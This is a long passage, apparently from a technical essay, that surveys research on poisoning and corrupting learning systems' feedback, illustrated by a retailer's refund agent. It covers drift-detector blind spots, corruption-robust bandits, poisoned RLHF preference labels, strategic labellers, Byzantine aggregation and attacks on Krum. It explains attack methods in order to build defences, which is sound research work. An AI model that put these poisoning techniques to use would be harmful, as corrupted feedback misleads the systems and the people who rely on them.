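Some changes also escape detection. Most detectors compare the data in two windows of time. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, prove that this leaves blind spots, and that their shape depends on the choice of windows. If two neighbouring windows of length l slide forward together, the detector misses any change that repeats with period l:

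f(t) = f(t + l).

If the retailer compares the last four weeks with the four before, a ring that is active one week in every four always has one active week in each window, so the averages match. The retailer could add a detector with five-week windows. A weekly pattern that repeats both every four weeks and every five must be the same every week, so over a long enough period at least one of the two detectors would flag this ring.

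In tests on artificial data, the detectors missed almost exactly the changes that the theory predicted they would miss. Hinder and colleagues also used a blind spot to help detect leaks in a water network. A detector with one-day windows reacted to weekends, but with one-week windows it ignored the weekly pattern and mainly found the leak.

Malware detection offers harder tests, because an attacker has to fool both the classifier and the drift detector. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, assumed that analysts would inspect the 500 most unusual programs in a month's data, which was 8% of one collection and 12% of the other. Larger alterations to a malicious program generally made it more likely to fool the classifier, but they could also make it look so unfamiliar that one drift detector, CADE, sent it to the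 analysts. Adding more poisoned training samples could similarly make an attack more likely to be detected. Another detector, Transcendent, was much easier to evade when it relied on an ordinary classifier's representation of the data.

In *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, Acharya and Zhang (2026) found that an attacker with full access to the classifier could make small alterations to malware without triggering the alarm. However, their least detectable attack changed the classifier's scores so little that it could have gotten at most about 1.2% more of the malware past any threshold. Larger alterations got more malware through but also caused more drift.

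The adapting classifier is also hard to protect. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports problems that fixed detectors don't have, and finds that defensive training designed for image attacks doesn't carry over to malware.

An attacker may also want to set off the alarm. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) distinguishes poisoning that slows a system's adaptation from poisoning that exaggerates it, and warns that false drift can waste scarce labels. If the retailer's auditors spent all 20 of their weekly checks on whichever product had the most unusual claims, the ring could stage a surge of claims about kettles while it stole perfume. Choosing some of the checks at random would prevent the ring from diverting all of them.

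## Limiting the effect of corrupted feedback

The retailer doesn't have to identify every false rating if it can limit the damage that false ratings do. A guarantee against poisoning is a proof that the harm stays below a stated bound as long as the attacker stays within a stated limit. It covers every attack within that limit, including those nobody has thought of, whereas an experiment covers only the attacks someone tried. But the proof also makes assumptions about the learner and the honest data, and the guarantee doesn't hold if any of them is false.

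Most guarantees assume a limit on either the contamination rate ε, the share of feedback that the attacker controls, or the corruption budget C, the total size of the alterations. The difference matters more the longer a system learns. An attacker with a fixed C eventually uses it up, so the learner can recover. If ε is fixed instead, the attacker can keep corrupting the same share of new feedback indefinitely, and usually the most that can be guaranteed is that the lasting error will be small.

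### A running average

Suppose the agent can refund customers who no longer want a lamp before they send it back. To decide whether this is worthwhile, it estimates how many lamps come back per advance refund. After each case, it updates its estimate θ:

θ ← (1 − η)θ + ηz,

where z is the number of lamps that the warehouse recorded as returned, normally 0 or 1. The learning rate η is the weight of the newest record. The honest average is 0.30, but an accomplice in the warehouse controls 5% of the records and always enters a 1. The estimate moves towards the average record, so its long-run expected value is

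0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.335.

If the system accepts any number, the accomplice can enter ten lamps for an order of one, which raises the long-run estimate to 0.785. Entering 1,000 would raise it to about 50. The same 5% of records can therefore raise the estimate without limit unless the retailer bounds the inputs. If the system treats any number above 1 as 1, the accomplice can raise the estimate by at most 0.035 or lower it by at most 0.015.

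As in Hu and Duan's one-number example, learning more slowly delays the shift but doesn't remove it. The expected estimate moves 63% of the way to 0.335 in 100 records when η is 0.01, and in 1,000 records when η is 0.001.

Even a shift of 0.035 can change a decision near a threshold. Suppose an advance refund saves £20 of staff time but costs the retailer a £30 lamp whenever the customer keeps it. At the true rate of 0.30, the expected loss is 0.70 × £30 = £21, so the agent should wait for the lamp. At 0.335, the loss appears to be £19.95, so the agent pays in advance. This mistake costs only £1 per refund while customers behave as before, because the two options are almost equally good near the threshold. But the accomplice's friends can now order lamps, get refunds and keep the lamps, so a small error in the estimate can be worth a lot to an attacker.

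Some attackers want to change only a single decision. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who corrupts training labels so that the model approves their loan. It proves that calculating exactly how much label corruption such a decision can withstand is NP-complete, so no known method does this efficiently in every case, and the paper offers approximations instead.

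### How an early attack misleads a bandit learner

The accomplice could also push the estimate down until the agent stopped making advance refunds. The agent would then get no new records to correct its mistake. This is called a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options and sees only the result of the option it takes. For example, the refund agent might be able to refund a damaged item at once, ask for a photograph, or ask for the item back. If it refunds the item at once, it never finds out what a photograph would have shown.

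Each option a has an average honest reward between 0 and 1, which the learner doesn't know. The gap Δ(a) is how far that average falls below the best option's. Regret is the reward lost by not always taking the best option, so it is the sum of the gaps of the options the learner took.

Active arm elimination, a standard method, tries the options in turn and permanently drops one when its average is so far below another's that chance is an unlikely explanation. Over T decisions, this takes roughly log T/Δ² tries of each, where Δ is the gap between the two options' true averages. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, point out that an attacker who corrupts the feedback from these early tries can make the learner drop the best option.

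Suppose two options earn average rewards of 0.7 and 0.5, and the learner will make 100,000 decisions. Ignoring constant factors, it tries each option about 290 times before dropping one. An attacker who lowers the better option's rewards by an average of 0.4 during those tries makes it look 0.2 worse instead of 0.2 better, using a budget C of about 116. The learner then takes the worse option almost 100,000 times and loses nearly 20,000 in total reward. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) describes the same weakness, in which an attacker can make regret grow in proportion to T once total corruption exceeds the order of log T.

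### From multiplied to added damage

A learner can limit the effect of corrupted feedback by requiring stronger evidence before it drops an option. If an attacker can change the rewards by at most C in total, the average of n rewards shifts by at most C/n, so the learner can add C/n to its margin of error. But this requires knowing C, and the wider margin reduces the learner's reward even if nobody attacks.

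Lykouris and colleagues solve both problems by running several copies of the learner, which they call layers. For each decision, the system picks layer ℓ with a probability of about 2^−ℓ. The attacker must choose an alteration before knowing which layer will receive it. If C is 100, layer 7 gets one decision in 128 and so receives less than one unit of corruption on average. That layer learns slowly, but almost as well as if there were no attack. When it drops an option, all the faster layers drop it too. The fast layers make most of the early decisions, and the slower, more robust ones correct their mistakes.

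*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) takes a simpler approach. Its method, BARBAR, gives every option at least a few tries, so one that looks bad can recover. BARBAR works in periods, each typically about four times as long as the one before. The worse an option looked in one period, the less often BARBAR tries it in the next. Each period uses data only from the one before, so the effect of an early attack fades, and distorting the averages in a later, longer period takes more total corruption.

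With K options, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the two bounds on regret are

Lykouris and colleagues: (KC + 1) × Σ 1/Δ(a)

Gupta and colleagues: KC + Σ 1/Δ(a),

where the sums cover every option except the best. In the first bound, corruption multiplies the cost of learning without an attacker. In the second, it only adds to it. The table compares them for three options, where the two worse ones have the same gap.

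| Gap | Corruption budget C | Multiplicative bound | Additive bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 6,020 | 320 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 60,200 | 500 |

These numbers show how the bounds grow, but they can't be used to predict losses because the missing constants can be very large. If the refund agent followed BARBAR exactly as published for a year of 52,000 decisions, with a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, the first period would last about 27,400 decisions, so the agent would choose among its three options at random for more than six months. Gupta and colleagues presumably chose the constants to make the proof work. A practical version could use smaller ones, but the published guarantee wouldn't apply to it.

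### What no algorithm can avoid

Corrupted feedback makes some loss unavoidable. Suppose one option always earns 1 and the other always earns 0, and an attacker makes them look identical for the first C decisions. Any learner can only guess during those decisions, so it loses C/2 on average. Gupta and colleagues prove that even a learner that knows C cannot avoid regret of this order.

Gupta and colleagues prove a bound that is K times larger, and BARBAR can lose that much. An attacker who corrupts the feedback for one whole period erases what the learner knew, and the learner then spends the next, much longer period trying all the options equally. Gupta and colleagues show how to avoid the factor K if the learner knows C, but leave open the case where C is unknown.

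*Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds* (Ito, Tsuchiya and Honda, 2022) proves a regret bound that grows only with the square root of C. This doesn't contradict the limit, because the paper counts altered rewards as real. A fake five-star rating earns the retailer nothing, so the retailer should care about regret measured in unaltered rewards.

If the contamination rate ε is fixed, C grows in proportion to the number of decisions T, and so does the bound. For attacks that hit decisions at random, Gupta and colleagues get a regret of about εT plus the usual regret from learning. With ε at 3%, that allows a lasting loss of about 0.03 per decision. No such guarantee covers the perfume group, which supplies half the ratings on missing perfume, because it can reverse what honest customers report and make a good option and a bad one look the same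 indefinitely.

The additive form has since become the standard benchmark, according to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026). Researchers have extended it to options described by d features, such as price or courier, when the reward is a weighted sum of those features. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) lists upper and lower bounds that both have the form d√T + dC, apart from constants and logarithms. For more general relationships between features and rewards, the known guarantees can be weaker. The bound in *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) includes a term of √(TC) for C corrupted decisions. With 52,000 decisions and 100 of them corrupted, that term is about 2,280 instead of 100. This is an upper limit on the harm, and an attacker may not be able to reach it.

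### A certificate against adaptive attackers

The bandit guarantees allow for an attacker who adapts, but they apply to choices between options, not to training a model on a stream of data. A certificate is a calculated upper bound on the harm from poisoning a particular learner. Some certificates assume a very well-informed attacker. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), for example, assumes one who knows the model's design, starting weights, training data and settings. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) write in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* that all the earlier certificates they knew of were for attackers who couldn't react as the model learned.

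In their setting, each new data point comes from the attacker with probability ε and from an honest source otherwise. The attacker sees the entire history and can choose any point in a permitted set. The next learned state θ′ depends only on the current state θ, the new data point and chance. This makes learning a Markov process, in which the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. The attacker's best plan is therefore a rule that assigns a point to each state.

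Checking every such rule is impossible, so Bose and colleagues bound them all at once. Let ℓ(θ) be the harm in state θ, and let h be any function of the state. They calculate

B = the largest value of ℓ(θ) + E[h(θ′)] − h(θ)

over all states and all permitted attacks, where E means the average over chance. The harm at each step is then at most B + h(θ) − E[h(θ′)]. When these terms are added up over many steps, the h terms cancel except for the first and last, whose effect on the average shrinks to zero. The long-run average harm is therefore at most B.

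We can work out the bound for the lamp estimate by hand. If the harm is the overestimate, θ − 0.30, and h(θ) = θ/η, the terms in θ cancel, leaving 0.05 × (z − 0.30), where z is the accomplice's entry. Since z can't exceed 1, B is 0.035. No accomplice can push the long-run average overestimate above 0.035, however they time their entries. Entering 1 every time reaches this bound, so the accomplice gains nothing by adapting here.

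For most learners, finding an h that gives a useful bound is much harder. Bose and colleagues worked out practical calculations only for estimating an average, with harm measured by squared error, and for classifying with a linear model.

### Tuning the learner

They also use the certificate to choose the learner's settings. They look for the settings that minimise

ordinary loss + κ × certificate,

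where κ sets how much protection matters compared with performance when nobody attacks. The calculation requires the distribution of honest data, which an operator rarely knows in advance. Bose and colleagues therefore averaged over similar datasets. For example, they tuned a classifier on pairs of handwritten digits such as 4 and 9, then tested it on 1 and 7. The settings may be poor if the new data differs too much from the old.

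One setting is the strength of regularisation, which pulls the learned weights towards zero. A regularisation strength of 0.1 would divide the lamp estimate's long-run value by 1.1. This would reduce the accomplice's upward shift from 0.035 to 0.032, but it would also lower the estimate without an attack from 0.30 to 0.27. If the accomplice wanted to push the estimate down, regularisation would add to the error.

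For estimating averages, Bose and colleagues instead added random noise to each update. In tests with 20-dimensional data, the tuned noise gave much lower error under attack than using no defence. This result is hard to reconcile with their assumption that the attacker sees everything. Such an attacker could work out what the estimate would have been without noise and attack as before, and the noise would add its own error. The improvement may therefore depend on the attack they used in the test.

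The classification results are easier to interpret. Bose and colleagues tested three kinds of attack on three image collections, with ε between 1% and 5%. The loss was always below the certified bound, so the worst possible attack would cause a loss between that of the strongest attack they tried and the bound.

They also tested a simple reward model on HelpSteer, a public collection of scored chatbot answers. The language model BERT turned each answer into a list of numbers, and the learner adjusted only a linear formula that predicted the score from those numbers. Settings with high certificates were also vulnerable to actual attacks. This supports using certificates to choose settings, but the certificate bounds only the formula's average loss over the long run, not the damage in the worst week or the behaviour of a chatbot trained with the formula.

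### Corrupted preference labels

A reward model that learns from comparisons gives each response a score r. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). A flipped label pushes both scores in the wrong direction.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) adds a separate correction, δ, to the difference in scores for each comparison. This allows the method, R³M, to treat a surprising label as a mistake instead of changing the scores to fit it. A penalty λ, between 0 and 1, discourages corrections. If the model gives a label a probability below 1 − λ, the correction raises it to exactly 1 − λ. For a very surprising label, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a size close to 1 in ordinary training, but R³M caps it at λ.

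Bukharin and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error of the learned scores that is proportional to

(s + m)/n,

where s is the number of corrupted labels, m the number of combinations of situations and responses, and n the number of comparisons. The error disappears as data accumulates only if s grows more slowly than n. If an attacker always corrupts 1% of the labels, part of the bound never goes away.

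In the theorem, the penalty is so high that every correction is zero, which makes R³M the same as ordinary training with the same limits on the scores. The bound therefore doesn't show that the corrections help, and the evidence for them comes from the experiments. In one experiment, Bukharin and colleagues flipped the labels of the clearest comparisons, which are the most damaging to get wrong, and trained simulated robots on the corrupted labels. The table gives each robot's performance with ordinary training and with R³M, as a percentage of its performance with the true reward.

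| Labels flipped | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 94% → 90% | 88% → 92% | 19% → 29% |
| 12.5% | 84% → 87% | 75% → 82% | 15% → 19% |
| 25% | 9% → 21% | 21% → 26% | 8% → 16% |

R³M did better in eight of the nine cases, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Neither method worked well when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

The researchers also trained Llama-2 7B on two public preference collections without adding any errors. When Claude 3 Sonnet judged the dialogue answers, the trained model beat the starting model 64% of the time with R³M and 60% of the time without it. R³M also helped when the researchers flipped labels at random. They didn't test an attacker who watched the model learn.

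### When the worst cases matter most

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, consider an adaptive attacker who sees each honest label before deciding whether to flip it and can flip at most C labels. To account for rare bad outcomes, the learner tries to maximise the average result in the worst fraction α of cases. With α at 0.2, an error in one of those cases can count five times as much as it would in an ordinary average.

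Their method gives less weight to comparisons about which the reward model is still very uncertain, because a false label can do the most damage there. The learner sets the weight before it sees the label, so the attacker can't use the label to influence its own weight. Over T rounds, the main part of the regret bound is

(d/κ)√(T/α) + dC/(κα),

apart from logarithms. Here d is again the number of features, and κ, unrelated to the trade-off setting above, measures how strongly preferences respond to differences in reward. The damage from corruption is again additive, but it is more sensitive to risk than the ordinary cost of learning. Changing α from 1 to 0.2 multiplies the first term by about 2.2 and the second by 5.

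Ni and Lai tested the method on a small artificial problem with nine possible strategies, 6,000 rounds and 20 flipped labels. When the learner knew how its actions affected the outcome, average regret under the four attacks ranged from 2,603 to 2,700, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a version that allowed for corruption but weighted every comparison equally.

A learner with no protection sometimes had lower regret than either. In those cases, the guarantee added more regret than the attacks did, although a different attack could reverse that result. The unprotected learner was overconfident, however. In every trial with 80 flipped labels, the true reward fell outside the range it predicted. The guarantee also requires a correct upper limit on C and records of what happened after each action that the attacker cannot alter. The accomplice in the warehouse would violate that last condition.

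### The distance from language models

A language model that learns from ratings doesn't meet most of these assumptions. The linear bounds grow with d, the number of features. A model with 7 billion weights isn't linear, but if it were, with each weight as a feature, the term dC would be 7 billion for one fully corrupted rating. The refund agent would need more than 130,000 years to make that many decisions, so the bound would be useless to the retailer. Bukharin and colleagues expect their analysis to extend to neural networks if the true reward is smooth enough, but their theorem covers only a finite table of situations and responses. Bose and colleagues leave deep learning to future work.

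The bandit proofs also assume that the average honest reward for each option never changes. If the retailer shortened its return period, the new rewards would count as corruption of the old ones, and the guarantee would measure success against the old policy. The retailer would also have difficulty verifying the limits on the attacker, because it can't observe C, and ε depends on how many accounts one person controls.

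Stored memories fit the theory even less well, because a note about a courier has no numerical value that the system could cap at 1. All these methods are designed to recover what the agent would have learned from honest feedback, so a perfectly protected agent could still learn to refund everyone if honest feedback rewards refunds.

The retailer could keep some decisions outside the language model. A bandit method could choose between the three ways of handling a damaged item, and a running average with capped inputs could estimate how many lamps customers return. Guarantees could then cover those two parts, but not how the language model interprets a customer's message.

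## Combining feedback from several parties

The guarantees against corrupted feedback assume that honest feedback points to one right answer. But parties who teach the same system may honestly want different things. Suppose the retailer asks five of them how large a claim the agent may pay without checking delivery. Finance wants a limit of £20, the auditors £30, support staff £40, marketing £50 and a customers' panel £60. More data won't reveal the correct limit, because the parties disagree about what the retailer should do, not about the facts. The retailer needs a rule for choosing a limit, such as taking the mean or the median, which are both £40 here.

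### Exaggeration, collusion and fake accounts

The two rules differ once a party tries to influence the result. To get a limit of £60 under the mean, the panel has to report

5 × 60 − (20 + 30 + 40 + 50) = 160.

When the limit is set at the median, this exaggeration achieves nothing. The panel's figure is above the median of £40, so reporting any other figure above £40 leaves the limit unchanged, and reporting one below £40 would only lower it. The same reasoning applies in reverse to finance and the auditors. As long as each party prefers limits closer to its own figure, it loses nothing by reporting that figure honestly.

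The panel can still move the median if it recruits someone from the other side. If finance agrees to report £60 in return for a favour, the limit rises to £50. The panel's organiser could also open four extra accounts that each report £60.

| Situation | Reports (£) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest disagreement | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | £40 | £40 |
| The panel exaggerates | 20, 30, 40, 50, 160 | £60 | £40 |
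| Finance colludes with the panel | 60, 30, 40, 50, 60 | £48 | £50 |
| Four fake accounts | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | £49 | £60 |

The retailer has to decide whose wishes should count when parties honestly disagree, and it needs a rule that gives them nothing to gain by exaggerating. To guard against fake accounts, it has to find out who is behind each account before it counts the reports. That doesn't help against collusion between real people. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) mentions a side market where people paid to have users of the news site Digg rate their articles highly. To detect bought ratings, the retailer needs evidence from outside the colluding group, such as audits.

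### Exaggeration in preference training

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study exaggeration when a system learns from people's comparisons. In their model, each of k labellers compares n fixed pairs of actions. Labeller i values an action a in situation s at

θᵢ · φ(s, a),

where φ lists the action's features and θᵢ holds the weight that the labeller gives to each one. A strategic labeller answers as if its weights were different. The system should maximise the labellers' average true value. It is strategyproof if no labeller can ever do better by misreporting, whatever the others report.

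One of their examples fits the refund agent. Suppose the panel cares only about speed and the auditors care only about evidence. Asking for a photograph scores ½ on each, while refunding at once scores ¾ on speed and 0 on evidence. If both parties are honest, the photograph totals 1 and the instant refund totals ¾, so the agent asks for the photograph. But the panel can pretend to dislike evidence as much as it likes speed. The photograph then appears to be worth ½ − ½ = 0 to the panel, and its total falls to ½. The instant refund still totals ¾, so the agent refunds at once, which raises the panel's true benefit from ½ to ¾.

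Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a similar lie defeats MaxMin-RLHF, a method that chooses the policy best for the worst-off labeller. A labeller who pretends to suffer under a policy can appear to be the worst off and so decide the outcome.

They also prove that a single labeller can make the result almost worthless to everyone. Suppose ten reviewers each give correct decisions a weight of 1 on a scale that goes up to 10. An eleventh gives a weight of 10 to long replies, which nobody really cares about, because the policy with the longest replies benefits him slightly. His report can outweigh the other ten combined. The example depends on the others using only a tenth of the scale. If the retailer made every labeller's weights add up to the same total, this trick would fail, though the smaller lie about photographs might still work.

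Preventing all such lies can reduce the total value to the parties. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if three or more options can win, a voting rule that no voter can manipulate must always choose the same voter's favourite. Suppose that voter values its favourite option at 1 and another at 0.99, while the other four parties value the second option at 1 and the first at 0. The rule picks the first option, with a total value of 1, although the second would give 4.99. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this argument to prove that a strategyproof method with k labellers may achieve only 1/k of the best possible total, even with unlimited data. This is a worst case, and it assumes that labellers can have any preferences. It doesn't apply to the refund limit, because each party prefers figures closer to its own.

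### A median of learned preferences

The proposed method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, relies on a similar restriction. For each labeller, it calculates the weights that best explain their answers (the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE) and a range of other plausible weights. It then takes the median weight across labellers for each feature separately. Because the weights are uncertain, it considers every median the ranges allow and chooses the policy with the best worst-case value.

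The proof assumes that the system can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. Under that assumption, the system should maximize every feature with a positive median weight and minimize every feature with a negative one. Only the sign of the median matters, so a labeller who wants more speed gains nothing by exaggerating that preference. But the assumption excludes the photograph example, where the agent has to give up some speed to get evidence. Many of the retailer's decisions involve this kind of trade-off.

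Under this assumption, a labeller's gain from lying is at most proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. A hundred times as many comparisons would cut this limit to a tenth. The limit is higher if the comparisons leave some policies poorly tested, including policies that nobody wants, because a false report could lead the system to any of them.

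Leaving out constants, logarithms and the quality of the comparisons, the bound on the loss of average value is

√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

The first term covers the difference between the median and the mean, and the second covers errors in estimating the weights. If the number of labellers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to stop the second term from growing.

The first term is too optimistic when preferences are lopsided. Suppose 60 of 100 labellers give leniency a weight of 1, while the other 40 give it −3. The mean weight is −0.6 but the median is 1, and adding labellers in the same proportions changes neither. The proof assumes the median converges to the mean, which need not happen unless preferences are spread evenly around their average. In this case, the method would serve a majority that mildly favours leniency at the expense of a minority that strongly opposes it.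 The guarantee against lying also covers only one labeller acting alone, not a group or someone with several accounts.

### Several agents with corrupted feedback

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where several agents act in the same environment and each has its own reward. For example, the retailer's refund agent might negotiate with a courier's claims agent. Each training record contains two histories of what the agents did and, for each agent, a label showing which history was better for it. An attacker sees all the records and can rewrite up to a fraction ε of them, where ε is less than one half.

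The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans where no agent can do better by changing only its own. Failure is the sum of what each of the n agents could gain by making such a change. If the honest data covers every relevant kind of behaviour, corrupting a fraction ε of the records adds a term of roughly nε to the bound on this failure. If the data covers only the equilibrium and departures from it by one agent at a time, the term is roughly n√ε. With 1% of records corrupted, ε is 0.01 but √ε is 0.1, so incomplete data can make the same attack much more harmful. More data of the same kind doesn't remove either term.

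No practical algorithm is known for either result, because finding a Nash equilibrium is too hard in general. Nika and colleagues therefore also consider a coarse correlated equilibrium, where the agents follow a shared plan and none would gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. Their algorithm for this weaker goal keeps the √ε bound and runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. The result assumes linear rewards. It also treats false records as an attack on the data, so it doesn't show whether the retailer and the courier would gain by exaggerating their preferences.

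### Leaving out the outliers

Engineers who train one model on many machines face a related problem. Each machine calculates an update to the weights from its own data, and a server combines the updates. A Byzantine machine may send the server anything, because of a fault or an attack. The retailer would face this problem if each branch trained the refund agent on local claims.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that no method that adds up the updates with fixed weights can tolerate even one Byzantine machine. As with the panel's £160, one machine can send a number that brings the sum to any chosen value, whatever the others send.

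One alternative is to take the median of each number in the updates separately. Another is the trimmed mean, which *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee* (2021) defines as the average of the values left after dropping an equal share of the highest and lowest. If the reports are £20, £30, £40, £50 and £160, dropping £20 and £160 gives a trimmed mean of £40.

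Blanchard and colleagues' own method, Krum, selects a single update that lies close to many others. If up to f of n parties are Byzantine, Krum adds up each update's distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the update with the lowest total. For the same five reports and f = 1, £30 and £40 tie for the lowest total.

These methods need an honest majority. Krum requires n to be at least 2f + 3, so it can tolerate one bad party out of five, or 48 out of 100. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a guarantee for a slightly different version whenever f is below n/2. The squared error is at most

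6(1 + f/(n − 2f))

times the spread of the honest updates, measured by their average squared distance from their mean. With 100 parties, this factor is 6.75 for 10 attackers and 153 for 49. The guarantee therefore weakens sharply as the attackers approach half, and also as honest parties disagree more.

Attackers can exploit honest disagreement even when they are a minority. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest machines send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1. Two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so the model moves in the wrong direction. The paper also shows how attackers can defeat Krum by all sending the same small step in the wrong direction, because the zero distance between their updates looks like strong agreement.

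A single attacker can also succeed. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) reports a test with ten parties in which Krum selected the malicious party's update in 26 of 40 rounds. The attacker achieved its aim, and the model still performed well overall, so the operator would not have detected the attack by checking the model's general accuracy.

More data per party can help by bringing honest updates closer together. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) proves that the trimmed mean's error is roughly proportional to

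α/√n + 1/√(nm),

where α is the share of Byzantine machines, m is now the number of machines, and n the amount of data on each. If every branch had a hundred times as much data, both terms would fall to a tenth. This assumes that the honest branches all see the same mix of claims. The number of weights matters too. Under weaker assumptions about the data, *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) finds that taking medians or trimmed means one number at a time can be √d times worse than the best achievable error. For a model with 10,000 weights, that is a factor of 100.

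### Honest minorities

An update can be far from the majority without being false. *PIRATE* (2019) notes that Krum excludes updates too far from the majority and that most such methods work poorly when parties have different kinds of data.

Suppose the retailer combines updates from twenty groups of customers. In nineteen groups, asking for a photograph of the damage works well. The twentieth consists of blind customers, many of whom can't easily take a useful photograph, so its update would make the agent ask for one less often. Krum won't select this update, and a trimmed mean will probably discard the part that reduces these requests. The agent could keep failing these customers indefinitely, even though their feedback is accurate and they have the most to lose.

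A simple average would give them a twentieth of the influence, which may not be enough to help them either. A better remedy is to let the agent learn different responses for different circumstances, such as offering a phone call to customers who can't take photographs. The retailer then has to check that the circumstances are real, because a fraud ring could also claim special needs.

### When most of the data is bad

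When only half the data is honest, it may be impossible to tell from the data alone which half that is. For this case, *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) proposes list-decodable learning, in which the learner produces a short list of candidates, at least one of which is close to the truth.

The method works because an attacker's false data can shift the answer only a little if it resembles the honest data, while false data that differs greatly forms a separate cluster, which becomes its own candidate. If a share α of the data is honest, a list of about 1/α candidates is often enough, or about ten when 10% of the data is honest.

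A small amount of trusted reference data can then decide between the candidates. Charikar and colleagues call this semi-verified learning. Suppose half the feedback on cracked kettles implies that 90% of claims are justified, and the other half implies 30%. The retailer inspects the kettles from ten claims picked at random. If at least seven are cracked, it accepts the 90% estimate. Otherwise, it accepts the 30% estimate. If one of these estimates is correct, the test picks the wrong one about 1% of the time. The inspections would help little if the retailer let customers choose which kettles to return.

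The number of checks needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so choosing among 1,000 takes about ten times as many checks as choosing between two. The large untrusted dataset is therefore still useful because it narrows the possibilities to a few that a small sample can test.

The list can also preserve a minority's view. Charikar and colleagues point out that a learner can treat any one group in a mixed population as the honest data and everyone else as noise, so a group that is large and different enough gets its own candidate. But if the retailer uses its reference data to choose a single winner, it discards the minority's candidate. Blind customers need the agent to keep two answers and use each where it applies.

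Better accuracy can require a much longer list. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, study data that follows a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. To get within a distance e of the true mean, they need about

exp(log²(1/α)/e²)

candidates, apart from a constant in the exponent, and they prove that no method can do much better. With that constant set to 1 and a quarter of the data honest, the list has about 2,200 candidates when e is 0.5 and over 20 trillion when e is 0.25. Earlier methods couldn't reach such accuracy at all, and the length of the list doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. Halving the error also requires about 16 times as many trusted examples. The result is an important theoretical advance, but a retailer would do better to ask a question with only a few plausible answers.

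If the same people label many cases, trusted checks can also identify the bad labellers. In *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Zeng and Shen (2023) assume that a share α of workers are honest but make mistakes at a rate of at most η, while the rest may lie and collude. The workers who give a wrong answer then make up at most

1 − (1 − η)α

of the crowd, on average. If 80% are malicious and honest workers make mistakes 1% of the time, this is 80.2%. A larger majority must be right, so the system can accept its answer. When the majority is smaller, the system asks a trusted expert and removes the workers who were wrong. The malicious workers must either answer correctly or risk removal. Zeng and Shen prove that the number of expert checks doesn't grow with the amount of data.

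However, their theorem requires η to be below α/16, so if only 20% of workers are honest, those workers must be wrong less than 1.25% of the time. Support staff who never see the kettle are unlikely to be that accurate. Removing a worker also achieves little if the same person can return under another name.

### Making raters earn influence

Resnick and Sami's influence limiter, designed for systems that recommend books, films or articles, makes no assumption about how many raters are honest. Each rating changes the system's prediction of how much a particular user will like an item. If that user later rates the item, the system can calculate whether each earlier rating improved or worsened the prediction. For the refund agent, an audit could replace the user's later rating.

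The system limits each account's influence so that the most harm its next rating can do is

its net contribution so far + c/n,

where n is the number of fake accounts the system should withstand and c is the total damage it will accept. Suppose the retailer can express prediction errors in pounds, accepts £500 of damage and expects up to 1,000 fake accounts. A new account can then do 50p of damage. If its ratings have improved predictions by £20, it can do up to £20.50, but its net damage can never exceed 50p. All 1,000 accounts together can do at most £500 of net damage. A rater who wants more influence has to make the predictions better, so honest rating is the best way to get it.

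Honest newcomers have little influence at first, so the system loses some of their information. Resnick and Sami prove that the loss per honest rater grows in proportion to log(n/c), and that no other method can avoid a loss of this order in the worst case. A random guesser may look like an expert until the system has seen many ratings, so limiting the influence of guessers also limits that of experts. If an attacker can create unlimited accounts, a robust system has to ignore all raters.

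*SybilGuard* (Yu et al., 2008) objects to reputation systems in general because fake identities can behave well at first, then do much more damage than they contributed. The influence limiter avoids this if it measures contributions and damage in the same units. But if the retailer counted every correct rating equally, a fraudster could gain influence by rating £5 claims correctly and then use it on a £1,000 claim.

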